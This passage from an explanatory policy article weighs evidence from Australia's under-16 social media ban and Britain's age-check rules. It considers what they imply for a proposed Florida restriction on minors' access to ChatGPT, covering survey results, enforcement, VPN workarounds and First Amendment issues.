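eSafety found no significant change after three months in children's sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. Most children (65.4%) said the ban had not affected them. More reported a negative effect (19.9%) than a positive one (11.5%), though before the ban 43.8% had expected to be worse off.

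The March compliance update had found no notable change in complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse either, according to Shepparton News.

These results provide little evidence about whether leaving social media is good for children, because so few of them left. About 13% of the children in the survey went from having an account to having none, and most of those still used the platforms without one. Even if losing an account had raised each of those children's wellbeing by one point on a ten-point scale, the average for the whole group would have risen by only 0.13 points. The ban also applied to every child in Australia, so researchers had no comparable group there to measure against. The first survey took place near the end of the school year and the second early in the next, which may also have affected the answers.

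### Whether partial compliance helps

Regulators in both countries argue that an imperfect system can still do some good. Ofcom says checks work on the sites that use them properly, but not yet across the whole market. eSafety says it is too early to judge the Australian ban by its outcomes, and that small effects can matter across a whole population. But it expects the changes in what children consider normal to have little lasting effect on their behaviour unless platforms carry out age checks properly.

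The Australian government blames the platforms for the slow start. It accuses them of delaying compliance to discourage other countries from passing similar laws, according to CNA's *Australia's social media ban turns one, but most teens are still online* (2026).

Penalties have also been slow. eSafety announced in March that it was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* explains that the regulator must prove a platform failed to take reasonable steps, and that showing some children still have accounts is not enough. TikTok received the first fine a day before the ban's first anniversary. It has to pay A$364,000 for allegedly withholding documents, not for letting children keep accounts.

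Critics reply that age checks push people toward less safe services. A British and Irish association of technology law teachers told Ofcom that people who move to pornography sites without checks may find pirated or illegal material there. Ofcom's data show that some of those sites gained visitors, which supports the claim that people move to them.

The evidence for such a move in Australia is weaker. The share of children using the streaming site Kick rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, but in a survey of 803 that is a rise from about two children to nine. Messaging rose much more, but a group chat with school friends is not obviously less safe than TikTok. The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, because a child who hides an account may be less willing to ask for help. However, publicity before the ban may have made parents unusually attentive during the first survey.

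In late 2026, Australia passed a law requiring online services to protect children from content that glorifies eating disorders, crime or extremism, and to let users turn off algorithmic feeds. It takes effect in November 2027. Hannah Jarman, a Deakin University researcher who doubted the ban from the start, told AAP that this was a better approach.

### Rules for chatbots

Australia's account ban doesn't cover stand-alone chatbots such as ChatGPT. Separate industry codes have applied to AI companions since March 2026. They use age checks to try to keep minors from sexual conversations and from content that encourages self-harm, but they don't bar minors from chatbots altogether. In this respect they resemble New York's new law more than the order Florida wants against OpenAI.

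Children who lost social media accounts do not seem to have turned to chatbots instead. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. However, the second survey took place just as the codes began to apply, and too few children had lost their accounts for this to be a strong test.

The main duties in Britain's Online Safety Act may not apply to private conversations with chatbots, because they cover search services, pornography publishers and services where users see one another's content. The British government has said it plans to bring chatbots under the Act, and it has considered a minimum age for using them.

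The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 already lets British ministers require specified internet services to keep out children below a chosen age, or to withhold particular features from them. Its wording seems broad enough to cover a whole chatbot or only its companion features. In June 2026, the government announced that it would use the power to ban under-16s from certain social media services, with the rules expected to take effect in spring 2027.

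### What applies to Florida

Australia's experience suggests that a rule works poorly if companies can wait to ask users their age. Florida's HB 3 may have the same weakness, because it sets age limits without expressly requiring checks. The proposed Safe Screens Act would require companies to determine users' ages, but this would address the problem only if the state also limited repeated attempts to pass the checks and tested whether they worked. Florida would also need to count the children who still had access, since a company can report closing many accounts while most minors remain on its service.

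VPNs would be a bigger problem for one state than for a whole country. A British user has to appear to be abroad, but a teenager in Miami would only have to appear to be in Atlanta, where ChatGPT would work in the same language and at the same price. At least 27 states have age-check laws for adult sites, so a Floridian trying to avoid those checks has fewer states to choose from. But no other state bars minors from ChatGPT, so a VPN connection through any of them would work. OpenAI could look for other signs of residence, such as a billing address, but it would have little of that information for people who don't sign in.

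Florida also has less bargaining power. A company gives up much less by leaving one state than by leaving Britain, as Pornhub's and Bluesky's withdrawals from individual states suggest. But large companies have already built age checks for other countries and could use them in Florida at little extra cost.

The only advantage a single state has is that the effects of its rule are easier to measure. Researchers could compare Florida's teenagers with similar ones in states without the rule, which eSafety can't do within Australia because the rule there is national. They would need to survey both groups before Florida's rule took effect, as eSafety did with more than 4,000 children in Australia.

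The largest difference is legal. Neither Britain nor Australia has an equivalent of the First Amendment, so their governments did not have to justify these laws under the scrutiny American courts apply to restrictions on speech. In Florida, a company challenging an age gate could cite the unchanged wellbeing figures to argue that it burdens speech for little benefit. The state could answer that the Australian platforms never properly enforced the ban, but it would then have to explain why enforcement would be better in Florida, where users could appear to be outside the state just by connecting through a VPN server in Georgia.
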